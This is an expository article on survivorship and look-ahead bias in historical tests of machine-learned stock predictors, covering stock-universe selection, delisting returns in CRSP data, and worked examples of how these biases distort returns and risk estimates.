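# Survivorship and Look-Ahead Bias in Historical Tests of Machine-Learned Stock Predictors

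## What is a historical out-of-sample test, and where can the future leak into it?

A historical out-of-sample test evaluates a forecasting model on past data that was not used to build it. The researcher picks a date in the past, fits the model to data from before that date, and compares its predictions with what happened afterward. Traders call this a backtest. Finance researchers rely heavily on these tests because they can't rerun the stock market and few want to wait ten years to learn whether a model works. The result is meaningful only if no information from after the chosen date entered the model or the test's set-up. The set-up includes the choice of which stocks to test, which gets less attention than the model does.

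The test uses a panel of returns, a table with one row for each trading day and one column for each stock. Each cell holds the stock's return, the percentage change in its value over that day. Cells are blank before a company joins the exchange and after it leaves. The US data behind *STOCK-JEPA* (2026), a neural network that predicts share returns, cover 10,152 securities that were tradable at some time, including those that have since disappeared. They were never all tradable at the same time. The universe at a given date is the set of stocks that a model may choose from, or that the researcher scores it on, at that date.

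Two stretches of time do the work. The estimation window, or in-sample period, is the past whose data the model uses as input. The test window, or out-of-sample period, is the later stretch on which the researcher scores the output. A single pair of windows gives a verdict on a single period, so researchers usually move the date forward and repeat the exercise, which makes it a walk-forward test. Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, forecast monthly US returns in this way, for about 5,000 stocks in a typical month. Their first three rounds run as follows:

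| Round | Estimation window | Dates of the forecasts | Test window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 1963 – Dec 1986 | month-ends, Jan – Dec 1987 | returns of Feb 1987 – Jan 1988 |
| 2 | Jan 1963 – Dec 1987 | month-ends, Jan – Dec 1988 | returns of Feb 1988 – Jan 1989 |
| 3 | Jan 1963 – Dec 1988 | month-ends, Jan – Dec 1989 | returns of Feb 1989 – Jan 1990 |

The boundary between training and test periods needs care. The last training inputs in round 1 date from December 1986 and are paired with the return of January 1987. Peng and Wang therefore finish fitting only after January 1987 ends, and their first forecast is for February. Their estimation window grows by a year each round. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) instead drops old years, using 27 four-year blocks with three years for training and one for testing.

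### Two kinds of model

Some models forecast returns. Peng and Wang forecast the return of stock $i$ over the next month as $\hat R_{i,t+1} = f(X_{i,t})$, where $f$ is a neural network and $X_{i,t}$ is what investors knew at time $t$. The inputs are 153 characteristics of the firm, such as its accruals, and 8 figures for the economy as a whole. The researcher then ranks the stocks by forecast, simulates buying the top group and selling the bottom group short, and measures the combined return.

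The other kind estimates how stocks move together. It outputs a covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for every stock, in which each entry is the average product of two stocks' deviations from their own mean returns. Dividing an entry by the two stocks' standard deviations gives their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. An investor can use the matrix $\Sigma$ to compute the variance of any portfolio with weights $w$ as $w^\top \Sigma w$ and pick the weights that make it smallest.

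The difficulty is noise. A thousand stocks make 499,500 pairs, and a few years of daily returns cannot pin all of them down. Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2025), in *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks*, give the cost for the textbook case of independent, normally distributed returns. If an investor builds the minimum-variance portfolio of $n$ stocks from $T$ days of data, its expected variance afterwards is the best attainable variance multiplied by about

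$$1 + \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{n}{T}.$$

For 1,000 stocks and 1,200 days, the factor is six. This is why people use shrinkage, which pulls the noisy matrix towards a more regular one, using either a formula or a trained network. Bongiorno and colleagues use a network that adjusts only the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and leaves the eigenvectors alone. The eigenvectors are portfolios that were uncorrelated with one another in the estimation window, and the eigenvalues are the variances of those portfolios. They train the network to minimise the variance of its portfolio over the next few days.

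Manolakis, Bongiorno and Mantegna (2026), in *Physics-Informed Singular-Value Learning for Cross-Covariances Forecasting in Financial Markets*, train a related network to forecast the correlations themselves. For each test year, they train it on data from 1995 to the end of the previous year. In the test, it uses the correlations between two separate groups of stocks over 500 trading days to forecast the correlations between the same groups over the next 240. A trained estimator therefore needs both a training history and an estimation window, whereas a fixed shrinkage formula needs only the latter.

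A forecast of next month's return can be scored with one later return per stock, but a forecast of a 240-day correlation needs 240 later returns from both stocks in the pair. If one of the companies fails on day 90, the full set of returns doesn't exist. The easy solution is to keep only stocks with prices throughout the test window, which is a full-horizon survival filter.

### Which stocks may take part

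Whether a stock is eligible at date $t$ must be computable from what was public at $t$. A universe that follows this rule is called a point-in-time universe. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, state the same condition for trading rules in general, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, say that future inputs should not affect an earlier decision. A researcher can check this by deleting everything that became public after $t$ from the database and running the selection again. If the list of stocks changes, the selection rule used future information.

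A document often becomes public later than the date it carries. A company's accounts for December come out weeks or months later, and the company may revise them after that. To forecast October 2023, Peng and Wang use the latest accounting figure available by 30 September. For a trade on day $t$, Bongiorno and colleagues use data only up to day $t-1$, because the closing price of day $t$ does not exist until the day is over.

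Bongiorno and colleagues' universe is also an example of stock selection without future data. On each trading day, they take the 1,000 largest companies by market value among US-listed stocks that meet their trading requirements, using data up to the day before. The requirements include a long record of regular trading, but only before the selection date. About 4,000 different stocks appear on the list between 1990 and 2024. A company that was highly valued in 1999 but worthless by 2002 remains on the 1999 list, as it should.

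One clause in their rule excludes any stock that leaves the exchange within the next five trading days, which appears to require knowledge of the future. They defend it by noting that US rules require a company to give the exchange ten days' written notice before it files to delist, so the departure is already known by then. This is a reasonable defence for delistings that companies initiate, but exchanges also remove stocks on their own initiative. A rule based on the date of the notice itself would avoid the problem.

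Suppose a test starts in 2010 but uses today's members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It would include companies that joined the index in 2018 during the earlier years of growth that got them in, and it would omit companies that shrank and dropped out. This is easy to fix. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* uses the members as of the end of each training period and keeps them for as long as prices exist, even if they leave the exchange during the test year. Xu and colleagues report a related uncertainty in CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency trading system built on a language model. Its designers justify their choice of prominent coins with market values from June 2024, but some of their tests cover periods in 2023, and there is no record of when they chose the coins.

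Selecting stocks for complete price histories over the whole test period also leaks future information, but the error is harder to notice because the requirement looks like ordinary data cleaning. Shen (2026), in *Quantum Kernels and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, deliberately built both a valid and an invalid universe of Chinese shares. On each day, the valid universe contains the 450 largest stocks among those with prices on more than 90% of the preceding 252 trading days. The invalid universe is fixed from the start and contains the 450 stocks with the fullest price records over the whole of 2020–2025, so a gap in a stock's 2025 prices can exclude it from a trade in 2021.

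Requiring steady news coverage has the same effect. FinCon, a trading system made of several language-model agents, used only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. A firm that collapses early in the test has less time to collect 800 articles. Kong and colleagues add that the press tends to cover companies that are still active, so firms that fail or quietly disappear are scarce in any sample that relies on news coverage. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how the rule affected FinCon's returns.

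Besides the list of stocks, future information can leak in through the model's inputs and targets. Shen predicts the return over the next 20 trading days, so each training window has to end 20 trading days before the forecast. Otherwise, its last targets would include returns from the test period. *STOCK-JEPA* drops examples that straddle the border between training and test data, and rescales the data using averages computed only from the training period. Keeping careful track of dates prevents these leaks.

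A language model's weights can encode information from after the test date, even if the researcher carefully dates the documents in its prompt. For example, a model trained on text up to 2024 may already encode how 2020 turned out. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias, and *DatedGPT* (2026) offers models trained only on text up to a set date as a remedy. This problem is separate from the choice of stock universe, and solving one does not solve the other.

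### Why stocks leave an exchange

All three failing rules favour stocks that stayed listed, so it matters why the others left the exchange. Delisting, the removal of a stock from an exchange, has four common causes.

Takeovers are the most common reason for a delisting. According to the World Federation of Exchanges' *Global delisting trends*, mergers and acquisitions make up more than 60% of delistings worldwide. Slides from EDHEC (2026), a French business school, also list mergers as the main contributor to the high rate of departures in the United States. A bidder normally has to offer more than the market price to win shareholders over, so the holder's last return is usually a gain.

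In the opposite case, the company goes bankrupt, and its shareholders often lose nearly everything. Similarly, an exchange may remove a company for breaking its rules. The usual grounds in the US, according to the software maker's site edgar.tools, are a share price or market value below the minimum, too few shareholders, and late filings. Such a company's shares have usually been falling for some time. They may continue to trade off the exchange, where there are fewer buyers, and the holder typically takes a further loss.

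A company may also delist by choice, and its shareholders may then gain or lose. A controlling owner may buy out the other shareholders at a premium, or the company may delist to save the expense of a listing and leave them with shares that are hard to sell. Voluntary delistings are generally below 10% of the yearly total in the World Federation of Exchanges' figures.

A filter that drops every delisted stock removes some of the best outcomes along with some of the worst. Survivors can therefore look better or worse than the full set, depending on the mix of exits, which changes with the economy. Around 30% of delistings were involuntary in 2023, an unusually high share. The choice of return to record for a delisted stock can also change the sign of the error.

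Investment funds, the source of much of the theory, are simpler in this respect. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues followed 2,071 US equity funds from 1962 to 1995 and compared each fund's return with the average for funds of its type. Survivors beat that average by 0.10% a month, while funds that merged into another fund trailed it by 0.19% and funds that closed trailed it by 0.45%. A merger is usually a way to close a failing fund, but for a company it is more often a sale at a good price, so results on funds do not carry over to stocks without adjustment.

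### Survivorship bias and look-ahead bias

Survivor bias and look-ahead bias are easy to confuse. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart 1997), an earlier version of the fund study, defines survivor bias as the effect of testing only funds that still exist at the end of the period, and look-ahead bias as the effect of considering only funds that survive some minimum length of time. Survivor bias is a property of the data set. A commercial disc of fund returns since 1976 that omits every fund no longer operating has it before anyone runs a test. Look-ahead bias usually comes from the method. Suppose a researcher has complete data, including dead funds, and asks whether funds that did well over the past three years also do well over the next three. A fund that closes in year two has no three-year record and drops out, so the test is biased even though the data are complete. *Eliminating Look-Ahead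 Bias in Evaluating Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (2001) also warns that standard methods applied to a survivorship-free sample still suffer from look-ahead bias.

Carhart uses "look-ahead" more narrowly than is usual today. Look-ahead bias now usually means the error that results when a simulated past decision uses any information that became available only later, such as a revised balance sheet or the next day's closing price. This includes information about which stocks or funds survived.

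A full-horizon survival filter brings in both errors at once. Let $U_t$ be the stocks eligible at date $t$, $H$ the length of the test window, and $L_i$ the last date on which stock $i$ has a price. The filter replaces $U_t$ with

$$U_t^H = \{\, i \in U_t : L_i \ge t + H \,\}.$$

Nobody at date $t$ can know whether $L_i \ge t+H$, so the rule contains look-ahead bias. It also contains survivorship bias, because it keeps only stocks that still existed at a later date. For example, with a decision date of 31 December 2019 and a test window of 240 trading days, the rule deletes a company that sold itself to a rival in May 2020 and another that went bankrupt that September. An investor could have bought either stock on the decision date.

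A sample limited to stocks still alive at the end of the study, date $T$, uses the condition $L_i \ge T$ instead. The two conditions are the same for the last test window, where $t + H = T$, but the end-of-study condition is stricter for earlier windows. In a study from January 2015 to December 2024, it requires stocks to survive ten years past the first decision, while a one-year filter never requires more than one. In a footnote about funds, Carhart and colleagues likewise treat end-of-sample selection as look-ahead selection that reaches further ahead for earlier dates.

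A filter of this kind is legitimate if it uses only information that was public on the date of the decision. A researcher who trains a model at the end of 2019 can leave stocks that vanished in 2016 out of the 2016 training examples, because their disappearance was public knowledge by 2019. Doing so may still be unwise, since the model then learns only from companies that lasted.

The filter is also hard to spot from the outside in a walk-forward test. The company that went bankrupt in September 2020 still appears in the rounds for 2018 and 2019, when it had a full year of prices ahead of it. The panel contains plenty of companies that later stopped trading, and a researcher can truthfully describe the database as free of survivorship bias, even though no stock stops trading during its own test window.

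## How does keeping only surviving stocks change a measured result?

A survival filter shifts an average by an amount that depends on how many stocks leave and how differently they performed. Let $q$ be the share of eligible stocks that leave the exchange during the test window, $m_S$ the average score of the survivors and $m_L$ the average score of the leavers. The score can be a return, a squared forecast error, or anything else that the researcher averages over stocks with equal weight. The average over all eligible stocks is

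$$m = (1-q)\,m_S + q\,m_L .$$

A researcher who applies the filter reports $m_S$ in place of $m$. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$m_S - m = q\,(m_S - m_L).$$

The share $q$ grows with the length of the test window. The bracket is the difference between the survivors' average return and the leavers' average return. Even a large $q$ causes no bias if the two averages are equal, while a small $q$ can cause a large bias if the leavers did much worse. For example, if 1% of stocks lose all their value while the rest gain 8%, the survivors' average overstates the average for all stocks by 1.08 percentage points.

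Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured how long US shares lasted in CRSP, the price database most academic researchers use. Between 1926 and 2006, a quarter of the shares disappeared within 3.3 years and three quarters within 14, which suggests a $q$ of roughly 8 to 10% a year.

Here is an invented example with a more modest 6%. Of 1,000 stocks, 940 survive the year, rivals buy 35, and 25 fail.

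| Outcome | Stocks | Return | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 940 | +8% | +7.52 points |
| Takeover | 35 | +20% | +0.70 points |
| Failure | 25 | −60% | −1.50 points |
| All | 1,000 | | 6.72% |

An investor who put the same amount into every stock made 6.72%, but the filtered test's result is 8%, a gap of 1.28 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. The 60 stocks that left averaged −13.33%, 21.33 points below the survivors, and 6% of 21.33 is 1.28.

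If those 25 failed companies had instead survived and returned the usual 8%, the true average would rise to 8.42% while the survivors still showed 8%. The gap would be −0.42 points, so keeping only survivors would make the market look worse than it was. With 60 leavers and the same returns for failures and buyouts, the error is zero when exactly 9 fail and rivals buy the other 51. Kong and colleagues write that survivorship bias leads to systematic overestimation, but their inequality holds only if the non-survivors do worse than the survivors, which isn't always true of stocks.

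For forecast errors, the sign has the opposite meaning because smaller errors are better. If leavers are harder to forecast, $m_L$ is larger than $m_S$, and the filtered test gives an error that is too small.

The gap in average return between surviving and non-surviving stocks can be large even if the survivors were no better as investments on the decision date. Carhart proves this for funds in the 1997 version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*. If all funds have the same expected return and those whose returns fall below some threshold close, the average return of the remaining funds will exceed the true average. If returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% and the worst 3.5% of funds close, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, all of it due to luck.

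### Variance and the left tail

The example gave every survivor the same return, which hides the effect on risk. Suppose instead that the survivors' returns follow a normal distribution around 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. The variance across all 1,000 stocks is

$$\sigma^2 = (1-q)\,\sigma_S^2 + q\,\sigma_L^2 + q(1-q)(m_S-m_L)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_L^2$ are the variances within the survivors and within the leavers. In squared percentage points, the three terms come to 587.5, 93.3 and 25.7, for a total of 706.5. The true standard deviation is therefore 26.6%, against 25% for the survivors. The 25 failures make up 2.5% of the stocks and account for about 16% of the variance.

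Keeping only survivors changes the left tail much more than the variance. About 1% of the survivors lose more than half their value, against 3.5% of all the stocks. An investor who picks 20 stocks at random has roughly a 40% chance of holding at least one of the failures, compared with zero in the filtered data. One failed stock costs the portfolio 3% of its value. Kong and colleagues describe this thinning of the left tail by writing the market's distribution as a mixture of survivors and non-survivors and then dropping the non-survivors.

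Leaving out takeovers has the opposite effect on measured risk from leaving out failures, as it does with returns. If 35 stocks are taken over at a return of +20% and none fail, the true standard deviation is 24.7%, because the acquired stocks all earned similar returns. The survivors' standard deviation is 25%, so keeping only survivors slightly overstates risk.

Real failures also tend to happen together, and holding many stocks protects less against losses that come at the same time. Similarly, more funds in Carhart's data disappeared in years that followed a bad year for the market. Keeping only surviving stocks is therefore likely to hide the most risk in a slump.

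Daniel and colleagues split 1926–2006 into ten-year periods and compared the 500 largest US stocks at the start of each period with the 500 largest at the end. The end-of-period list, which relies on hindsight, had much lower measured risk, including smaller falls from peak to trough. However, a company can get onto that list by growing as well as by surviving, so the difference is probably larger than filtering for survival alone would produce.

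### What a takeover does to a stock's volatility and correlations

A takeover target's shares usually keep trading for several months between the bid and the deal's completion, but they trade quite differently during that time. Van Tassel (2016), in *Merger Options and Risk Arbitrage*, studied 3,836 bids for US companies from 1996 to 2012. The median target's shares jumped 27% on the announcement and then traded 3.5% below the offer. This discount reflects the risk that the deal will collapse, as about one in five did.

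While a cash bid is pending, the price is roughly a weighted average of two values:

$$P \approx p\,V + (1-p)\,F .$$

Here $V$ is the cash offer, $F$ is the share's value without a deal, and $p$ is the probability of success implied by market prices. Suppose a $100 stock receives a $130 offer and $p$ is 85%. The price rises to $125.50, and both the jump and the discount are close to Van Tassel's medians. Only $15 of that price still moves with the company's business. Business news that would have moved the old share price by 2% now moves the new one by about 0.24%, so volatility has fallen by almost nine tenths.

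Multiplying every return by 0.12 doesn't by itself change the correlations. They fall because the price now also moves on news about the deal, such as a regulator's objection, and most of that news is unrelated to the wider market. If the stock's correlation with the market was 0.5 before the bid and deal news adds movements of 0.5% a day, the correlation drops to about 0.22. However, Van Tassel cites earlier work by Mitchell and Pulvino, which found that returns from holding takeover targets become more sensitive to the market when it falls sharply.

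After a cash deal was announced, the target's implied volatility (the future volatility priced into its options) fell by more than 60% on average if the deal later succeeded, but by 25% if it failed. A survival filter keeps the targets of failed bids, which stay listed, and removes the targets of successful ones, so the test loses the group whose volatility fell most.

Keeping only surviving stocks deletes a delisted stock's whole record in the window. The cash deals in Van Tassel's sample took 3.7 months on average, so a company that receives a bid in month three of a 240-day window is typically delisted by month seven. The deleted data include its two months of ordinary trading before the bid. A company that receives its bid in month ten is usually still listed at the end of the window, so it stays in the sample with its final months of flat prices.

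About a quarter of the bids in Van Tassel's sample offered the buyer's shares. After such a bid, the target's price follows the buyer's, so the two become more correlated, and the target can become more volatile if the buyer is the riskier company.

Keeping only surviving stocks removes a larger share of a correlation matrix than of a list of returns, because each correlation needs two stocks. If 6% of the stocks leave, 11.6% of the pairs contain at least one of them. In the formula for the error, $q$ is therefore almost twice as large when the score is an average over pairs rather than over stocks.

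The direction of the effect on the covariance matrix is less certain. Daniel and colleagues state that a database with survival bias has smaller covariances. This makes sense for failures, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and failing stocks are volatile. Targets of cash bids have small covariances, so deleting them raises the average. Correlations could well be higher among survivors, since a company close to bankruptcy, like a bid target, moves mostly on its own news. The net effect depends on the mix of reasons that stocks left the market.

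### Why learned models are more exposed

Keeping only surviving stocks can change a trained model as well as its score, because the list of eligible stocks usually supplies the training examples too. Testing a fixed shrinkage formula on survivors may give a wrong score, but it does not change the formula.

Bongiorno and colleagues build each training example by picking a random past date and a random group of stocks from those eligible the day before. The network receives the group's returns over the preceding 1,200 days, and the researchers score its portfolio on the covariances over the next five days. Their rule against stocks about to leave the exchange therefore applies to training as well as testing, although few companies leave in any five-day period. Manolakis and colleagues draw their examples in a similar way, but their correlation experiment excludes every stock that will leave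 within 240 trading days. They acknowledge "mild survivorship conditioning" in that experiment.

The effect on training is easiest to derive for a model that minimises squared error, as the network of Manolakis and colleagues does. With enough data, such a model learns the average outcome among examples with the same inputs. Call the inputs $x$. If the training data contain only survivors, the model learns the survivors' average $m_S(x)$ when it should learn the average over all stocks with those inputs. Its forecast is off by

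$$q(x)\,\bigl(m_S(x) - m_L(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of stocks with inputs $x$ that later left. This is the same formula as before, but the error now varies from stock to stock. Subtracting a constant from every forecast won't repair it.

If the training and test data both leave out failed stocks, the test won't reveal the error. The model learns that stocks which have fallen a long way recover, and in the test data they do. Adding the failed stocks back to the test exposes the problem, but fixing the model requires retraining it on data that include them.

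The second reason for concern is that a model may favour the kind of stock that fails most often, whereas the market-wide gap describes an investor who buys every stock. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 stocks in the example had fallen sharply before the test began. Of these, 85 survive and return 20%, 12 fail and 3 receive takeover bids. Everything else in the example stays the same.

| Group | Stocks | Survivors' average | True average | Gap |
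|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen stocks | 100 | 20.0% | 10.4% | 9.6 points |
| Other stocks | 900 | 6.8% | 6.3% | 0.5 points |
| All stocks | 1,000 | 8.0% | 6.7% | 1.3 points |

The error for the fallen stocks is more than seven times the error for the market. A strategy that buys the fallen stocks and sells the others short appears to earn 13.2 points but actually earns 4.1. Two models that favour different kinds of stock will have errors of different sizes, so keeping only surviving stocks may also affect which model looks better.

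The investment firm Alpha Architect (2016) retells how Eric Crittenden, as a student, tested a strategy of buying stocks at their lowest price in a year and shorting those at their highest. The strategy did very well in the test but lost money when he traded it. His database contained only companies that had survived, and stocks that survive after hitting a low have often rebounded. The firm adds that the opposite trade is more profitable when delisted stocks are included. Its account includes no figures, and trading costs may have contributed to his losses.

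Fund data allow a better check, because Carhart's study reports both exit rates and errors by type of fund:

| Type of fund | Share disappearing each year | Overstatement of annual return among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive growth | 4.5% | 1.9 points |
| Growth and income | 3.3% | 0.4 points |
| Long-term growth | 2.9% | 1.1 points |

As expected, the type of fund with the most exits has the largest error. But growth and income funds disappeared slightly more often than long-term growth funds, yet their error was less than half as large, so the gap in returns between survivors and funds that disappeared must also have differed by type. Across all types, the funds that disappeared were also slightly more volatile, with a monthly standard deviation of 4.88% against 4.53% for survivors.

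Leaving out delisted stocks can inflate the returns of some groups more than others, and it isn't always obvious which groups. Alpha Architect reports results by Beaver, McNichols and Price, who sorted US stocks by their price relative to the company's accounting value and measured returns with and without data on delistings. Including the delistings cut the average annual return of the cheapest stocks from 30.1% to 24.6%, and that of the expensive stocks from 10.2% to 2.4%. One plausible reason for the larger drop among expensive stocks is that heavy losses shrink a company's accounting value, so a company in trouble can look expensive on this measure.

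For a strategy that buys one group of stocks and shorts another, the error is the gap in the first group minus the gap in the second. The common strategy of buying cheap stocks and shorting expensive ones would have earned 19.9 points without the delisting data and 22.2 points with them, so omitting the data understated its return.

### Filters on the past

Many studies also require a complete record before the decision date. Bongiorno and colleagues accept a stock only if it took part in the closing auction on at least 95% of days in every one-year stretch of the five-year estimation window. This rule excludes recently listed companies and those with long trading halts or major restructurings. It uses no future information, so an investor could have applied it on the morning of the decision, bought the resulting stocks, and earned their average return.

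Requiring a long price record narrows the result to stocks that have one. In *End-to-End Neural Shrinkage of Indefinite Pairwise Correlation Matrices...*, Bongiorno and Villassero (2026) selected up to 1,500 of the largest US-listed stocks that passed their trading screens, every five trading days from 2000 to 2025. They required an unbroken price record for only the last 20 days. Of the resulting stock-and-date combinations, 17.15% had fewer than 1,200 valid daily returns, 8.45% had fewer than 600, and 3.48% had less than a year. Requiring the full 1,200 days would have excluded about one in six combinations.

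Excluding stocks with short records changes the average by the same formula as a survival filter. If $r$ is the share of stocks with short records, the average for stocks with full records differs from the average for all stocks by $r$ times the difference between the two groups' averages. Unlike with a survival filter, an investor can tell the groups apart on the decision date. A researcher can therefore deal with a filter on past records by describing the sample accurately, for example as "large US companies with five years of regular trading", and not claiming that the model works on new listings. Describing the sample doesn't fix a filter on future survival, because an investor can't know which companies will still be listed in a year.

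Other filters based on past data narrow the result in ways that readers may overlook. Bongiorno and Villassero require a share price of at least $10, which probably excludes many companies well before they fail. This is a legitimate way to reduce failures in the test because the price is public, but the result provides little evidence about trading in low-priced shares. They also remove stocks with exceptionally low volatility over the last 5 or 20 days, because a minimum-variance portfolio would otherwise concentrate in them. That rule probably excludes many companies with a pending cash bid. Manolakis and colleagues use a similar rule as well as their 240-day filter, so their network's data probably include few stocks in the middle of a takeover.

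Even stocks with long, unbroken trading records disappear at a substantial rate. According to figures from Daniel and colleagues, US shares disappeared at about 8% a year over their first 3.3 years, about 10% a year from then until year 14, and about 8% a year over the following two decades. A researcher who requires five years of continuous trading therefore still has to decide how to score the stocks that disappear in the sixth.

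## What return should a delisted stock be given?

A database can include every company that ever traded and still be biased, because a stock's last exchange price is often not what its holder ended up with. Shares that closed at $1.00 on their final day on the exchange may fetch only 40 cents afterwards. The move from one price to the other is the delisting return, here −60%. Let $P_0$ be the price on the decision date, $P_L$ the last exchange price, and $V$ what the holder then received or could sell for. Leaving dividends aside, the holder's return is

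$$\frac{V}{P_0}-1=\frac{P_L}{P_0}\,(1+d)-1, \qquad d=\frac{V}{P_L}-1 .$$

A test that stops at the last exchange price sets the delisting return $d$ to zero. This causes little error for most completed takeovers, because the price has already moved close to the offer, but it can leave out a large loss when a company fails.

### The losses missing from the data

Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that CRSP lacked correct delisting returns for most stocks delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy and other negative reasons. The database included these stocks and their price falls before delisting, but not the final loss. Many such stocks continue to trade over the counter, through dealers rather than on an exchange. Shumway used these over-the-counter prices to estimate the missing returns and found large losses.

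He also found that these delistings were generally surprises. If investors had expected them, the last exchange price would already have reflected the damage and the missing return would have been small. Even when a company is visibly in trouble, its removal surprises investors, possibly because exchanges have much discretion over when to enforce their rules. So a researcher can't justify omitting the loss by assuming that the model would have sold in time.

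Shumway's remedy is to replace a missing delisting return with a loss of 30%. Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026), in *Rewriting CRSP's History*, apply it when CRSP's numeric code for the type of delisting is between 400 and 591. That range covers liquidations and removals by the exchange but not mergers.

For Nasdaq stocks, Shumway and Warther (1999) estimate in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* that missing performance-related delisting returns should be replaced with a larger loss, −55%. They also found that the stocks became much harder to trade after delisting, so an investor selling many shares might have received less than the quoted price.

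Shumway and Warther then looked again at the size effect, the finding that shares in small companies earn more on average than shares in large ones. After the correction, they found no evidence that Nasdaq had ever had a size effect. Missing losses could create such a pattern. Suppose that 8% of the smallest companies and 1% of the largest fail in a year, and that the database omits a final loss of 55% each time. In equal-weight portfolios, the omission adds 4.4 points to the annual return of the small companies and 0.55 points to that of the large ones, which raises the apparent size effect by almost 4 points. Shumway and Warther note that their result is hard to reconcile with most explanations of the size effect as a reward for risk, since a real reward should remain after the losses are counted.

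Leaving out the losses on delisted stocks can make a strategy's return look too low as well as too high. Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007), in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies*, found that including delisted companies raised the measured returns of strategies based on earnings and cash flow, but lowered the return of one based on accruals (the part of earnings that a company has not yet received in cash). Delisted companies are unusually common in the lowest tenth of stocks on all these measures. The earnings and cash-flow strategies short that tenth, so they gain from the extra losses, while the accruals strategy buys it and loses.

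### How CRSP records delisting returns now

In 2022 CRSP released a new file format that includes delisting returns in the main return series. In the old format, researchers had to merge them in from a separate table themselves. CRSP made its last release in the old format in January 2025, so work on later data has to use the new one.

Drechsler (2025), in *CRSP CIZ Data*, a set of training slides for users of the database, illustrates the change with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008:

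| Date in 2008 | Price | Return on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | $16.09 | |
| 16 September | $0.30 | +42.9% |
| 17 September (delisting date) | $0.13 | −56.7% |
| 18 September (after delisting) | $0.052 | −60.0% |

A missing delisting return can distort a monthly test much more than a daily one. Lehman's return for September 2008 is blank in the old monthly series and −99.7% in the new one. A researcher who used only the old monthly series and skipped blanks would have recorded a return of −6.2% for August and then nothing. The same omission would have mattered less in daily data, because the daily series already showed a fall of 99.2% from the end of August to 17 September.

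According to *FlagType MU* in CRSP's documentation, the daily files list the delisting fields on the trading day after the delisting date, so a program that ends each stock's history on its delisting date will omit the final loss. A researcher who adapts old code to the new format but still merges in the separate table will count the loss twice, turning Lehman's −60% into −84%.

The new monthly returns still don't include every final loss. CRSP's user guide says they include delisting returns "if appropriate", and Schwarz and colleagues worked out what this means by rebuilding the new monthly returns from the old daily ones. They matched the new figures in delisting months after making two changes to Shumway's procedure. They left missing delisting returns unfilled, and they set the delisting return to zero if the payment date was more than 30 days after the delisting date. A researcher who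 wants Shumway's correction still has to add it.

These cases are now rare. Delistings explain the difference between the two formats in roughly 490 of the 3.7 million monthly returns from 1926 to 2023, or about 0.1% of the returns that differ. Those 490 or so returns differ by around 14 percentage points on average, but their rarity suggests that CRSP has filled most of the gaps that Shumway found. Schwarz and colleagues also compared the two formats on long-short strategies built from 68 stock characteristics. The average monthly return changed by only 0.34 basis points (0.0034 percentage points), including the effect of all the other changes to the monthly returns.

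CRSP has also replaced its numeric delisting code with four text fields, which cover the corporate action, its completion status, the reason and the type of payment (CRSP, 2025). Researchers therefore have to translate a rule such as "codes 400 to 591" into these fields. Readers may also struggle to tell which rules a study followed. Schwarz and colleagues estimate that a third of the articles in five leading finance journals over 25 years analyse CRSP returns, and they found none that named the file format.

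### What each convention does to a portfolio

Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of 100 stocks. On a day when the other 99 don't move, one stock leaves the exchange and its holders lose 60%. The true return on the portfolio is −0.6%. The measured return depends on the researcher's convention:

| Convention | Return recorded for the stock | Contribution to the portfolio's return that day |
|---|---|---|
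| Drop the stock from the test | none | 0 |
| Score zero | 0% | 0 |
| Move the last exchange value into cash | 0%, then interest | 0 |
| Impute Shumway's figure | −30% | −0.30% |
| Impute the Nasdaq figure | −55% | −0.55% |
| Record the actual loss | −60% | −0.60% |
| Assume a total loss | −100% | −1.00% |

If 2.5 of the 100 stocks fail like this in a year, the same rate as in the earlier example of 1,000 stocks, they lower the true annual return by 1.5 points. The conventions in the table give reductions from 0 to 2.5 points.

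These figures apply to a stock that still makes up 1% of the portfolio on its last day, as it does if the investor rebalances daily. An investor who put $10,000 of a $1 million portfolio into Lehman on 29 August 2008 and left it alone had $81 left at the close on 17 September, and then lost $48 of that to the delisting return. An investor who topped the holding up to $10,000 every day lost $6,000 to the same delisting return. The results of strategies that trade often, or that buy stocks after sharp falls, therefore depend much more on the delisting return used in the test.

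Dropping the stock, scoring zero and moving to cash all add nothing to the portfolio's return on the day of delisting. But dropping the stock also removes its earlier losses and spreads its weight over the 99 survivors from the start. *Is attention truly all we need?* (2025) takes this approach. It tests neural networks on 420 large companies, all with complete data in the test period, and justifies the choice partly by the need for a "going concern", an accountant's term for a business that can be expected to continue. This full-horizon survival filter would have excluded Lehman from a test that covered 2008.

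Giving the stock a return of zero keeps its earlier losses. Moving to cash does too, and adds interest on the proceeds, but the interest hardly matters here. At 4% a year, interest on the 40 cents in the dollar that the holder recovered would add about 0.01 percentage points to the portfolio's return over the next 150 trading days, compared with the 0.6 points lost on the delisting. Cash is a sensible place for the proceeds once the researcher has recorded the final loss. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) applies CRSP's delisting return, then invests what is left at the risk-free rate until the portfolio's next annual rebalancing.

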